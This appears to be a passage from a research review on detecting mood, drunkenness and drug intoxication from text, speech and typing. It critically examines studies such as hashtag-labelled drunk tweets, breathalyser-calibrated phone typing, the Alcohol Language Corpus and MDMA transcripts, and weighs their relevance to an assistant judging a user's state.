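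Early attempts to measure valence from posts counted emotion words. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, gives the example of a study that found more positive words in morning tweets, which was taken as a sign that most people are in a better mood then. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word counts with the emotions reported by 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so the counts explained at most about 4% of the variation in how people said they felt.

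In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...* (2019), Kross, Verduyn and colleagues had human judges rate the emotion in Facebook posts. The judges' ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt, but counts of emotion words did not, so the posts must have contained some evidence of mood that the counts missed. This is compatible with the low scores in Li and colleagues' study, because judging whether a post is positive or negative is much easier than choosing among 28 labels, and because the relationship between the judges' ratings and the writers' feelings may have been fairly weak, even though it was consistent.

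El-Tawil and colleagues tested valence and activation separately, using some models that analysed speech and others that analysed only transcripts. The transcript results are more relevant to typed messages, although people don't type exactly as they talk. The recordings that were not acted were 273 monologues of about two minutes each, and speakers rated themselves as soon as they finished. Two language models trained on outsiders' ratings of podcasts scored 0.62 and 0.64 for valence against outside raters, but only about 0.3 against the speakers. The outside raters scored just 0.35 against the speakers, so the models did nearly as well as people.

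The models could barely predict the activation that speakers reported. The two transcript models scored below 0.1 against the speakers' reports, but they scored only 0.11 against outside raters, so the words contained few clues to activation. The score of a model that analysed the audio fell much further, from 0.48 against outside raters to 0.03 against the speakers. People who sounded worked up often didn't report feeling that way. A system with the transcript models' strengths might detect that a user feels bad but be unable to tell whether the user is angry or sad.

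Valence was far easier to predict when the subject mattered to the speaker. An LLM rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. Agreement between its valence estimates and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and near zero at levels 1 and 2. If typed messages behave similarly, an assistant could judge a user's mood much better from an account of a divorce than from a request to reformat a spreadsheet.

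The 0.8 may be unreliable because it comes from a fraction of the 273 monologues, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. It may also be inflated if the most significant stories were the happiest and the saddest, because agreement scores tend to rise when the moods are further apart. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this doesn't rule that out, because very happy and very sad stories would cancel each other out in the correlation.

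### Diaries

Diary studies avoid most of the memory problem by collecting the text and the mood rating at the same time. A SemEval contest in 2026 used entries by US service-industry workers, who answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal. The winning system gave GPT-5 rated examples and asked it to label new entries (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026, *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*). Its estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. The organisers' baseline, a simple model built on BERT, reached 0.557 and 0.299.

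These are high scores for self-reported mood, but the task was unusually easy. Workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and 48% of the entries in the training data were just lists of feeling words, like "tired, stressed", which almost give the rating already. The essays alone were not much harder, with correlations of 0.685 and 0.500.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute the arousal score largely to workers whose earlier entries and ratings were available to the model as examples. In development tests, arousal correlations had stayed below 0.4. For valence, examples from other people worked about as well as examples from the same person. An assistant might have months of a user's messages, but it would rarely have the user's own mood ratings.

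The contest's second task was to forecast how a person's ratings would change by the next entry, which bears on whether to hold an angry email until morning. A simple formula that used only the previous rating achieved correlations of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal. Adding information from the text reduced them to 0.430 and 0.405. The winning forecast did slightly better than the simple formula, and it also used no text. Forecasts without text can do well partly because extreme moods tend to fade, which is predictable from ratings alone. In this dataset, what people wrote was little help in predicting whether their mood would last.

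### When the writer is wrong

In all these studies, writers can be wrong about their own emotions or unwilling to admit them. Some are also careless. Hryhoryeva and colleagues note that some diary writers gave the same rating at every entry. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of their writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because a person can feel something that the post doesn't show. Writers may also use different words for the same emotion, with one choosing "annoyed" where another would choose "angry".

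Random mistakes lower every score, including that of a perfect system. For correlations, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where reliability is the correlation between two reports of the same mood by the same person. If it were 0.7, for example, a system that knew everyone's true valence would still score only 0.84, and the diary result of 0.667 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.80. Some of the apparent failure to read felt emotion may therefore be noise in the self-reports. But they can't be pure noise, since no system could have predicted random ratings as well as the diary system did.

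Systematic mistakes are worse, because no such formula corrects them. If angry people tend to deny being angry, a system that correctly detects their anger is marked wrong, and a system trained on their answers learns to label them as not angry. Using outside readers' labels would not solve this. A reader may occasionally spot anger that the writer won't admit, but the studies above provide no way to tell those cases from ordinary misreadings, and there is no test for anger comparable to a breath test for alcohol.

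A better test would study people using an assistant for their own purposes. Researchers would ask them at random moments how angry they feel, because asking only when the system detects anger would leave out every case it missed. The question should come before the assistant replies, since the reply could change the answer. Asking again in different words would give an estimate of reliability. Researchers should also ask separately what users felt and what they meant the message to convey, as Bagdon and colleagues did for social media posts. The questions would have to be infrequent, because people who expect to be asked about their mood may start to write about it.

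The system should be given the same conversation history it would have in normal use, and outside readers should label the same messages with the same history. The analysis should then check whether the system can tell a person's angry messages from that person's calm ones, because otherwise it could score well by learning which users are often irritable.

For a decision such as delaying the resignation email, the researchers could also ask the user the next day whether they were glad it went out. That answer is also a self-report, and the user may rationalise what happened. But it would measure whether the delay was useful, which even a perfect anger score would not, because some people are furious and still right to resign.

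## Drunk-texting detection from posts labelled by hashtag

The first attempts to detect drunkenness from text relied on the hashtag "#drunk", which Twitter users sometimes added to their own posts. A program could gather these posts in bulk, whereas collecting thousands of drunk messages verified by breath test would require researchers to follow many people over many nights out.

This work dates from 2015 to 2020, and its classifiers are now outdated. The hashtag labels are a more lasting problem because they would also distort tests of newer models.

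### Words and typing style

Joshi, Mishra and colleagues (2015) introduced the task in *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk-Texting*. They labelled a tweet as drunk if its author had tagged it #drunk, #drank or #imdrunk, and as sober if the tag was #sober, #notdrunk or #imnotdrunk. They then deleted these tags from the text so that a classifier couldn't use them. The resulting Dataset 1 had 2,435 drunk tweets and 762 sober ones.

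People rarely announce that they are sober, and those who do may have a particular reason. For Dataset 2, the researchers therefore kept the same drunk tweets but used 5,644 other tweets from the same users, none with a drunk hashtag, as sober examples.

The classifier used two kinds of features. Word features recorded which words and two-word phrases a tweet contained. Stylistic features included spelling errors, capitals, repeated letters (as in "sooo") and tweet length. The classifier was a support vector machine, which weights each feature and places the boundary between the two classes to leave the widest possible gap between them.

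| Accuracy | Always guessing the commoner class | Stylistic features | Word features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 76.2% (drunk) | 75.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Dataset 2 | 69.9% (sober) | 70.3% | 77.9% | 78.1% |

On Dataset 1, a classifier using only typing style did slightly worse than labelling every tweet drunk. It labelled nearly every tweet drunk, including about 97% of the sober ones. On Dataset 2, where sober tweets were more common, it identified only 6% of the drunk tweets. Classifiers using word features beat labelling every tweet the same way by eight or nine points on both datasets, and adding typing style made almost no difference.

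The typing errors in the resignation message ("LETER", "wiht") are poor evidence that its author has been drinking, at least for a system that knows nothing else about the author. Alcohol may well cause typing errors, but sober people make them too, and the classifier couldn't compare a tweet with its author's usual typing. People and autocorrect also fix many errors before a message is sent. Bergeron (2026), in *Towards Intoxication Detection via Non-invasive Natural Typing*, used the typing process, including use of the backspace key, which the finished text doesn't show.

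### A harder test, with human readers

Joshi and colleagues also set aside 193 drunk and 317 sober tweets that appeared in neither dataset, choosing the sober ones by both methods. Three people also labelled these tweets, so the classifiers' scores can be compared with a human score.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Drunk tweets found | Sober tweets correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sober" | 62.2% | 0% | 100% |
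| Classifier trained on Dataset 1 | 47.3% | 81% | 26% |
| Classifier trained on Dataset 2 | 64% | 50% | 72% |
| Human readers, on average | 68.8% | 43.5% | 83.9% |

The better classifier labelled about nine more of the 510 tweets correctly than the constant guess did, a difference that could easily be luck. Kappa, which would be zero for the constant guess, is about 0.2 for this classifier and 0.3 for the readers. The words gave some indication of drunkenness, but not much. The readers could understand the tweets and still missed more than half of the drunk ones.

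The classifier trained on Dataset 1 did worse than the constant guess, although it had been about 85% accurate on tweets from its own dataset. Its training data may explain this. Every sober example came from someone who had chosen to mention being sober, so an ordinary tweet about traffic would have differed from the tweets it was trained on. About three-quarters of those tweets were labelled drunk, so the classifier would have tended to label unfamiliar tweets drunk too. Much of its 85% accuracy probably came from distinguishing tweets about drunkenness from tweets about sobriety.

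### What the hashtag records

A hashtag mainly marks what a post is about, so someone who adds #drunk may be drunk or may be telling a story about drinking. Joshi and colleagues describe a tweet tagged #drunk whose author had lost a bag the previous night and was grateful that the barman had found it. The author was probably looking back on the evening. The classifier labelled the tweet sober, which was counted as an error even though it was very likely correct.

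Drunk users who don't tag their tweets create the opposite error. In Dataset 2, any tweet without a drunk tag counted as sober, even if its author had posted a tagged one earlier that evening. The size of this error is unknown because nobody checked what users had drunk. It is also unlikely to be random, since people add the tag only if they notice they are drunk and are willing to say so publicly. Someone drunk who is writing to a former partner or a manager, for example, has little reason to label the message.

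The choice of tags narrows the sample further. According to Penn State's *Words used to describe alcohol intoxication may give clues to drinking habits*, the word "intoxicated" isn't commonly used and may suggest ending up in hospital with alcohol poisoning. If people use different words for different kinds of drunkenness, three tags will miss some kinds.

In another of the paper's examples, a Twitter user asks whether someone will take a woman on a date and insists that she really does like him. The user had tagged the tweet as drunk, but neither the readers nor the classifier identified it as drunk. The tag may be accurate, but a sober friend could have written the same tweet.

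Talk about drinking is also much easier to detect than drunkenness. When the researchers made a word cloud of the drunk tweets, the prominent words included "bar", "bottle" and "wine". They had first removed "drunk" and its variants from the cloud, which suggests that the word was still common in the tweets after the tags had gone. A classifier can score well on such tweets by learning the vocabulary of a night out. Used in an assistant, it might flag a sober restaurant owner who is writing a wine list and overlook a drunk user who wants to delete a folder. (Both users are invented.)

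People can sometimes recognise drunkenness from cues other than vocabulary. One tweet joked that Ireland's national dress was one's own vomit and then declared that the tweeter's family was lovely. The human readers recognised it as drunk, but the classifier didn't. Joshi and colleagues point to the humour and the sudden change of subject, which a list of words and short phrases doesn't capture well. A current LLM would have a better chance of classifying this tweet correctly.

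Some tagged posts don't come from individuals. Crocamo, Viviani and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Binge Drinking and Alcohol-Related Risky Behaviours from Twitter’s Users*, gathered about a million tweets using 23 alcohol-related hashtags and trained a classifier to recognise who had posted them. It attributed roughly 55% to bots, media outlets and businesses. The share is probably lower in Joshi and colleagues' data, because the 23 tags included #cocktail and #vodka, which bars use in advertisements, and bars are less likely to use #imdrunk.

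The flaws in these labels could make the 78% score either too high or too low. Some tagged posts are stories about last night and some drunk posts have no tag, so a system that recognised drunkenness perfectly would still be marked wrong on both. But a system that can't recognise drunkenness can raise its score by detecting words about drinking.

### Whose drinking, and when

Hossain, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Fine-grained Details on User Activities and Home Location from Social Media*, dealt with part of this problem by separating talk about drinking from reports of drinking at the time of the tweet. They took tweets from New York State that contained words such as "drunk", "beer" or "party". Crowd workers answered up to three questions about each tweet, moving to the next only after a "yes". Each question went to three workers, and the majority answer became the label. The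 researchers trained a separate support vector machine for each question, using words and phrases of up to three words as features.

| Question | Labelled yes / no | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tweet refer to drinking alcohol? | 3,238 / 2,321 | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.909 | 0.74 |
| Is it about the author drinking? | 2,044 / 579 | 0.844 | 0.966 | 0.901 | 0.88 |
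| Was the author probably drinking when they sent it? | 934 / 642 | 0.820 | 0.845 | 0.833 | 0.74 |

The last column is calculated from the numbers of yes and no labels. The classifier for the second question has an F1 of 0.901, only slightly above the 0.88 that answering yes every time would score. If the test tweets had the same mix of labels as the full set, the classifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered yes for about 63% of the tweets that weren't about the author's own drinking. The same calculation gives false-positive rates of about 11% for the first question and 27% for the third.

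The third result is the most relevant to an assistant and a real improvement on guessing. Sensibly, "hangover", "last night", "yesterday" and "was drunk" counted as evidence against drinking at that moment, while "now" and "here" counted as evidence for it. These clues would have helped with the tweet about the lost bag, which mentions the previous night.

The three classifiers probably work less well in sequence than their separate scores suggest. If the second classifier wrongly passes a tweet about a friend's drinking, the tweet goes on to the third, which was trained only on tweets about the author's own drinking. When Hossain and colleagues ran the sequence on New York City tweets, the third classifier marked 18,890 of the 23,110 tweets that reached it as yes, or 82%. In Monroe County, a more suburban area, the figure was 73%. The crowd workers had answered yes for 59%, and the classifier's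 test results imply a rate of about 61%. Either a larger share of the new tweets were written while the author was drinking, or the classifiers raised more false alarms in use than in testing.

The researchers had one check that didn't depend on anyone's reading of a tweet. They divided each area into 100-metre squares and compared the density of drinking-now tweets with the density of places selling alcohol. The correlation was 0.39 in New York City and 0.24 in Monroe County. This is modest evidence that the tweets tracked where people drink, but it can't show whether a particular author was drinking, because the densities can correlate even when many individual labels are wrong.

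Even a correct answer to the third question shows only that someone is drinking, so a tweet about the first beer of the evening counts the same as one about the eighth. Because the labels come from third parties, they also miss any drinking that the tweet doesn't reveal.

For an assistant, the approach is best suited to users who mention their drinking. A system that can distinguish "I'm three glasses of wine in, book me the 6 a.m. flight" from "I had three glasses of wine last night" provides useful information, because the user has volunteered that they are drinking now. The resignation message would fail at the first question because it contains no drinking word.

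### Heavy drinkers and drunk messages

*Understanding Psycholinguistic Behavior of predominant drunk texters in Social Media* (Maity, Mullick and colleagues, 2018) reported the highest accuracy in this literature, 96.78%, for sorting Twitter users into two types. The classifier did not judge whether a user was drunk at a particular moment, so this figure does not measure how accurately a computer can detect a drunk message.

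The researchers started from an existing set of labelled tweets, collected other tweets by the same users, and kept those that contained drinking-related words. Three of the researchers labelled these tweets, and a tweet counted as drunk only if all three agreed. They classed anyone with at least five such tweets as a "drunk texter", which gave 278 users. The comparison group was 278 users whose tweets contained none of 61 drinking-related words. Because the groups were equal in size, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

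The classifier used averages over many tweets, such as how often a user swore or wrote about food, family or anger. It scored 96.78% on weekday tweets and 96.14% on weekend tweets. These near-identical scores fit better with lasting differences between the two groups of people than with the effects of alcohol at the time of writing, which might have made weekend tweets easier to classify.

Some of those differences arose because the researchers selected one group for mentioning drinking and the other for not mentioning it. Words about eating and drinking were among the ten most informative features. But Maity and colleagues found similarly high accuracy when they compared the drunk texters with a random sample of users, so excluding drinking words from the comparison group can't be the whole explanation.

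Language differences may also account for some of the classifier's accuracy. The most informative feature was the use of "dictionary words", meaning words the analysis program recognised, followed by function words such as "the" and "of". The paper describes no language filter for the comparison group, which came from a random 1% sample of Twitter. A user who tweets in Spanish would use few words found in an English dictionary, and a screen for English drinking words would not exclude them. If there were many such users, the classifier was partly separating English accounts from the rest, and sampling users at random would not remove that advantage.

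Drinkers may not usually be so distinctive, however. Crocamo and colleagues looked for potential binge drinkers among accounts that seemed to belong to real people, and found them quite similar on average to the other users. But they trained their classifier on only 45 users, so it may have been poor at finding binge drinkers.

Maity and colleagues give three tweets as examples of drunk texting. One writer is trying to get drunk, and another compares alcohol and weed to ideal parents. Only the third claims to be drunk, and boasts that "my spelling's been pretty on-point considering how drunk I've been tonight".

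An assistant that inferred a user's current state from the type of user they are would repeatedly misjudge the same people. It would suspect that a regular weekend drinker was drunk when they were sober at work on a Tuesday, and assume that someone who hardly ever drinks was sober after too much champagne at a wedding. The study was meant to help organisations find people who might want support in giving up alcohol, and the type of user is more relevant for that purpose.

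### What newer models have and haven't been tested on

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether current LLMs can tell drunk writing from sober writing, and the closest recent studies measure something else.

In *Detecting Risky Behavior Related to Alcohol and Drug Use*, Plhák, Lebedíková and colleagues (2026) used 272,465 labelled messages from adolescents' private chats, mostly in Czech, and trained a BERT-based classifier to find discussion of alcohol and drugs. Private chats resemble messages to an assistant more closely than tweets do. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.817, and openly available LLMs did equally well. This is good evidence that current models can recognise when informal private messages are about alcohol or drugs, but it doesn't show whether they could recognise that a teenager was drunk when the conversation was about something else.

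Other studies predict how much people drink. *Leveraging ChatGPT and Other NLP Methods for Identifying Risk and Protective Behaviors* (2026) used texts from social media and dating apps to predict, among other things, whether the writers binge drink monthly, a habit like the one Maity and colleagues studied. Matero, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Daily Language to Understand Drinking*, came closer to measuring a momentary state. Their participants described their well-being each day and reported how many drinks they had consumed in the past 24 hours. Writing about social events was associated with drinking more, and writing about tasks with drinking less.

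That design fixes two problems with hashtag labels. Every participant reports their drinking, including people who would never announce it in public, and the researchers can compare each person's heavier drinking days with their lighter ones. But a participant could have had five drinks in the past 24 hours and be sober when answering the survey. The language patterns may therefore reflect the kind of day someone had rather than an effect of alcohol on their writing.

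LLMs might be better than the 2015 classifiers at detecting changes in style. *Better Call Claude* tested four of them on detecting sentence-level changes of author within a document, and they beat the baselines suggested for that task. A model that can do this might also detect when one person's writing becomes less careful over an evening. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the difference between two authors may be much larger than the change in one person's writing.

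Running a current LLM on the old hashtag collections would be easy, but its score would be hard to interpret. The model might score high because it recognises talk about drinking, or low because some of the tagged tweets are stories about the night before. Researchers could test the first possibility by removing every tweet that mentions alcohol or a night out and checking how far the score falls. To test the second, they would need to know how much the writers had drunk by the time they wrote.

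## Studies that measure drinking or drug doses

The surest way to know how much someone has drunk is to give them the alcohol and test their breath or blood before they write. No published study appears to have done this to find out whether the wording of ordinary typed messages reveals drunkenness. Researchers have run controlled studies of phone typing, transcribed speech and drugs other than alcohol, and have collected diaries in which people record their own drinking. Each lacks something an assistant would need, but they avoid the main weakness of hashtag labels such as those of Joshi and colleagues, which depend on what people choose to announce.

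### Typing on a phone after vodka

Mariakakis, Parsi and colleagues (2018), in *Drunk User Interfaces*, tested a phone app on 14 people over five sessions. At the first session, everyone used the app sober. At each later session, they used it sober, drank vodka until a breathalyser showed a set blood alcohol level, and used it again. The set level rose by 0.02% each session, from 0.02% to 0.08%, the US legal limit for driving. One of the app's five tasks was to copy a short phrase as quickly and accurately as possible. A model trained on the other participants' data then estimated each person's blood alcohol from their performance.

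Estimates from the typing task alone correlated with the breathalyser readings at 0.68 and were off by 0.016 percentage points on average. A constant guess of 0.04% would have been off by about 0.024 points if everyone had reached their set levels exactly. Typing therefore contains information about alcohol, but the average error was most of the gap between one dose and the next.

An assistant that receives only the finished text would get almost none of this information. The most useful measurements were the size of the fingertip's contact with the screen, the force and duration of each touch, and the distance between the touch and the centre of the key. The app also calculated how many typing errors people made and what share they went back to fix, but feature selection ranked neither among the most useful measures for typing. This was despite the researchers having switched off autocorrect,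 which made errors more likely to remain. Joshi and colleagues had found that spelling errors and other features of typing style added almost nothing to their classifier, and the phone study gives little reason to expect more from them.

An app with its own keyboard could record touches, as this one did. Mariakakis and colleagues suggest building such tests into everyday phone use. They propose, for example, a stricter version of Mail Goggles that would lock people out of their messaging app until the next day if they failed the test.

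The study had no placebo drink. Participants knew they had been drinking, so some of the change in their typing could have come from expecting to be clumsy or trying hard not to be. They also sat in a quiet office and copied phrases that someone else had written. No participant's target alcohol concentration was above 0.08%, and the effects are presumably larger in people who are very drunk.

### Comparing people with themselves

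Sober people differ so much in how they type and react that Mariakakis and colleagues found a model without personal adjustment unworkable. They tried two kinds of personal baseline. The simpler one subtracted each person's results at the first sober session from their later results. But people improved with practice, which could hide the effect of the alcohol. The researchers therefore also fitted a learning curve to each person's sober results from the whole study,

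$$Y = aX^b$$

where $Y$ is the sober performance to expect, $X$ reflects how many times the person has used the app, $a$ is their starting level and $b$ is how fast they improve. They then subtracted the curve's prediction from the results after drinking.

The researchers turned the estimates into a yes-or-no decision by counting anyone above 0.04% as drunk, so "sober" includes people who had drunk a little. The published percentages fit 33 drunk and 34 sober sessions, and the counts in this table are based on those totals.

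| Baseline, using all five tasks | Drunk sessions found (sensitivity) | Sober sessions left alone (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One sober session | 81.8% (27 of 33) | 61.8% (21 of 34) |
| Several sober sessions, in the comparison of baselines | 87.9% (29 of 33) | 91.2% (31 of 34) |
| Several sober sessions, in the comparison of tasks | 93.9% (31 of 33) | 82.3% (28 of 34) |

The main benefit of using several sober sessions as the baseline, instead of one, was fewer false alarms. The app wrongly classified 13 of the 34 sober sessions as drunk when the baseline was one session, and made this mistake three or six times when it was several.

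Mariakakis and colleagues describe the same set-up for both results with several sober sessions and don't explain why the figures differ. The totals of correct decisions are almost the same, at 60 and 59 out of 67. One version found two more drunk sessions but also raised three more false alarms. A slightly lower threshold would have that effect, and chance variation between two training runs could also produce a gap this small.

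A more serious reason for doubt is that everyone received the doses in the same rising order, so the session number nearly determined the dose. The learning curve also depends on the session number, so subtracting it may have given the model some information about the dose. This could explain one result that looks too good. Using only a task in which people reacted to one of four squares changing colour, the model had an average error of 0.001 percentage points, smaller than the 0.005 that the breathalyser's makers claim for the device. Using several baselines rather than one probably does help, since people did improve with practice, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

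Voice studies also get strong results by comparing people with themselves. C4TBH's *Detection of alcohol intoxication using voice features*, a research centre's summary of one experiment, describes participants who read tongue twisters aloud before drinking and then every half hour for up to seven hours. A model used changes in each person's voice to detect breath alcohol above 0.08% with 97.5% accuracy. The experiment had only 20 participants, according to PsyPost's *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (2024). The tongue twisters fixed the words in advance, so the experiment did not test whether drinking changes people's choice of words.

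An assistant could use months of a user's messages as a baseline, but it has no record of which ones the user wrote sober. If someone mostly chats with it while drinking late in the evening, the baseline would partly reflect how they write when drunk, and their sober messages might look unusual.

A departure from the baseline also doesn't show what caused it. Mariakakis and colleagues point out that tiredness impairs hand-eye coordination and short-term memory much as alcohol does, and they adapted their reaction tasks from a test of sleep loss. They scheduled each person's sessions for about the same time of day, 4 p.m. by default, to keep differences in tiredness from affecting the results, so they never tested whether the app could tell a tired person from a drunk one. The resignation message from the start of this report came at 1:40 in the morning, when a sober user may well be exhausted.

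Mariakakis and colleagues argue that it often doesn't matter whether someone is drunk or sleep-deprived, because there are many things people shouldn't do in either state. This is convincing for driving and fairly convincing for holding an email until morning. It is less convincing if the assistant tells a nurse who has just finished a night shift that they seem to have been drinking.

### Alcohol and choice of words

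The most direct evidence on alcohol and wording comes from speech. The Alcohol Language Corpus contains recordings and transcripts of 162 German speakers, each recorded once after drinking and once sober at least two weeks later. Blood alcohol after drinking ranged from 0.023% to 0.175%, so some speakers were far drunker than anyone in the phone study. All the speakers described pictures, answered questions, read texts aloud and gave the kind of commands a car's navigation system accepts.

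In *German Alcohol Language Corpus* (Schiel and Kisler, 2014), the share of dialect words in free speech fell from 5.6% when speakers were sober to 4.3% when they were drunk. The researchers had expected it to rise, since alcohol makes people less restrained. Ten of the 162 speakers did use significantly more dialect when drunk, and the researchers found nothing in those speakers' details to explain it.

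Schiel and Kisler suggest that the speakers, who knew they were taking part in a forensic project, tried to sound sober and overdid it. The speakers may instead have been more at ease at the second recording, which was the sober one and had the same interviewer. If Schiel and Kisler are right, a drunk user writing to their manager may also try to sound sober, and an assistant that treats casual language as a sign of drinking could be least accurate on the most important messages.

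Hesitations and slips were not a clear sign of intoxication either. In *Disfluencies in the speech of intoxicated speakers*, Schiel and Heinrich (2015) examined the 150 speakers who had reached at least 0.05%. In free speech, sounds like "um" rose from 2.23 to 2.5 per 100 syllables after drinking. Repeated words fell from 0.72 to 0.46 per 100 words, and false starts hardly changed. Individual speakers often differed from these averages.

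In spoken commands, only false starts changed significantly, rising from 0.59 to 0.82 per 100 words. Schiel and Heinrich conclude that commands are unsuitable for detecting intoxication from disfluencies. This is a problem for assistants, since much of what people type to them is a command ("move my 3 p.m. to Thursday"). Most disfluencies are also missing from typed text, because few people type "um" and they can delete a false start before sending.

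Early attempts to detect intoxication on this corpus had mediocre results, even with the voice available. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011), in *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, asked 79 people to judge whether speakers were drunk. They scored 55.8% on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best listener scored 70.0%. A classifier that used 4,368 measurements of the sound scored 66.6%. Adding language features and discarding uninformative features together raised that score by 0.7 percentage points.

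*Drink and speak* (Bocklet, Riedhammer and Nöth, 2011) compared five systems. The best single system used transcripts, which appears to favour text, but it also used the duration of individual speech sounds. Typed messages don't contain that information, so the system's success can't be credited to the words. The paper reports an accuracy of 68.6% on the final test.

A small experiment with human raters is consistent with these findings. *The Impact of Alcohol on L1 versus L2* (Offrede, Jacobi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which German speakers of Dutch drank either vodka or water and then spoke Dutch for two minutes. Two native speakers, who didn't know who had drunk what, gave the vodka group higher marks for pronunciation. Their marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument did not differ between the groups. The dose was low, so this is weak evidence about people who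 are clearly drunk.

Most of these studies counted simple features, such as pauses or dialect words. They did not test whether drunk people stray from their point or disclose things they would normally keep to themselves, and a current LLM might notice either. The corpus is free for academic use, so researchers could give an LLM only the transcripts and score its guesses against the blood tests. They would first need to remove pauses and false starts to make the transcripts more like typed messages.

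### Transcripts of people on other drugs

Researchers have had more success detecting MDMA (ecstasy) from transcribed speech. In *A Window into the Intoxicated Mind?*, Bedi, Cecchi and colleagues (2014) gave 13 people four capsules on separate days, in random order: a placebo, a lower and a higher dose of MDMA, and methamphetamine. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which capsule was which. About two hours after each capsule, participants talked for ten minutes about someone important to them.

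The analysis measured how closely the words in each transcript related to ideas such as friendship. A program represented every word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur in the same texts. The similarity of two words $a$ and $b$ is then the cosine of the angle between their lists,

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

For each idea, the program calculated the share of words in the transcript with a similarity to it above 0.1. The classifier used the shares for "rapport", "love" and "support", together with the total number of words.

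| Comparison | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Higher MDMA dose or placebo | 88% |
| Higher MDMA dose or methamphetamine | 84% |
| Methamphetamine or placebo | 69% |
| Higher or lower MDMA dose | 57% |
| Lower MDMA dose or placebo | 46% |

The classifier could detect a large dose but not a small one. With 13 people, each comparison had only 26 transcripts, so 88% means about 23 correct answers. Given the margin of error, neither the 57% for telling the doses apart nor the 46% is better than chance.

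The 88% accuracy is probably an overestimate. Bedi and colleagues chose the combination of features that gave the best accuracy, which tends to favour combinations that did well by chance. They also expressed each measurement relative to the person's own average over all four sessions, so the classifier needed three other transcripts from the same person, including some from sessions on drugs. The conversation also suited the drug, because MDMA tends to make people feel warm towards others and participants were talking about people they cared about. Most requests to an assistant would give people much less opportunity to express that warmth.

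In *Detection of acute 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA) effects across protocols*, Agurto, Cecchi and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers trained in one experiment, on 31 people, would work on transcripts from two others, with 36 and 13 participants. The best accuracy was 92% in one of these and 66% in the other. The paper is inconsistent about which was which, but the 92% almost certainly belongs to the smaller group, since 12 out of 13 is 92% and no whole number out of 13 gives 66%.

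These classifiers had an easier task than an assistant would. Their input was the difference between two sessions by the same person, and they identified which session had involved the drug. An assistant usually has only a single new message, and the user may not have taken anything.

Bedi and colleagues had studied the same 13 people, and their classifier had performed at chance when comparing the lower dose with placebo. Agurto and colleagues' best results in the new experiments came from that same comparison, according to the systematic review *Quantitative natural language processing markers of psychoactive drug effects* by Ahuja, Zaher and Palaniyappan (2025). Either the newer features and the easier task made a very large difference, or results from 13 people are too unstable to rely on. The larger group's 66%, about 24 of 36, is a safer guide to how well the method transfers.

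This research is still at an early stage. Ahuja and colleagues' review found 14 studies, with 406 participants in total, and no two analysed language in the same way. The results were too different in kind for the reviewers to combine statistically. None of the studies compared a classifier with a person's judgement of who was intoxicated.

Only two of the 14 studies used written material. In one, people took THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, or a placebo, and later wrote for ten minutes. A classifier distinguished the THC writing from the placebo writing with 87.5% accuracy, which is the closest any result in the review comes to detecting intoxication from a typed message. But the words associated with THC included "drug" and "weird". Some participants were apparently writing about being high, so the classifier may have detected the topic rather than intoxication, as with the drunk tweets.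 The other study used accounts that people wrote six to eight hours after taking psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms.

The review does not settle the question for alcohol because its search covered stimulants, psychedelics, cannabis and drugs like MDMA, but not depressants, which include alcohol. Success with one drug also does not reliably predict success with another, because a classifier that looks for affectionate language may work for MDMA but fail for a drug that makes some people affectionate and others quarrelsome.

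### Heavy drinkers and heavy days

Diary studies rely on people's own reports of their drinking rather than a laboratory dose, but they follow many more people through ordinary life. Nilsson, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,692 days of entries from 908 US restaurant workers in *Language-based EMA assessments help understand problematic alcohol consumption*. Participants described their current feelings in two or three sentences and reported how many drinks they had the day before. A language model converted the descriptions into numbers, and a second model used these to predict drinking.

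The language predicted differences in drinking between people better than changes within one person. When the researchers pooled each person's entries to predict their average drinking, the correlation was 0.37. It was only 0.13 for whether a person would drink more or less than usual that night, and 0.26 for drinking on the previous day. Squaring these correlations shows that the language accounted for about 14% of the variation between people, 2% for the coming night and 7% for the previous day.

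The correlation of 0.37 concerns what type of drinker someone is, as does Maity and colleagues' classifier of Twitter users. Neither shows whether someone is drunk tonight, which is the change within one person that an assistant would need to detect when deciding whether to hold an email.

The result for the previous day was probably better partly because people mentioned their drinking. Participants wrote more about hangovers after drinking more than usual. Most would have been sober when they wrote, so the result is not evidence that the model could recognise drunk writing.

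The entries also give a reason not to treat gloomy messages as a sign of drinking. People rated their mood very slightly higher on days when they went on to drink more than usual, and they wrote more about dinners and celebrations with friends. Drinking alone, however, went with feeling nervous, annoyed and irritated. An assistant that assumed unhappy users had been drinking would suspect many sober people along with the solitary drinkers, and would miss much of the drinking that people do in company.

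## Distress scored against clinicians, questionnaires and later events

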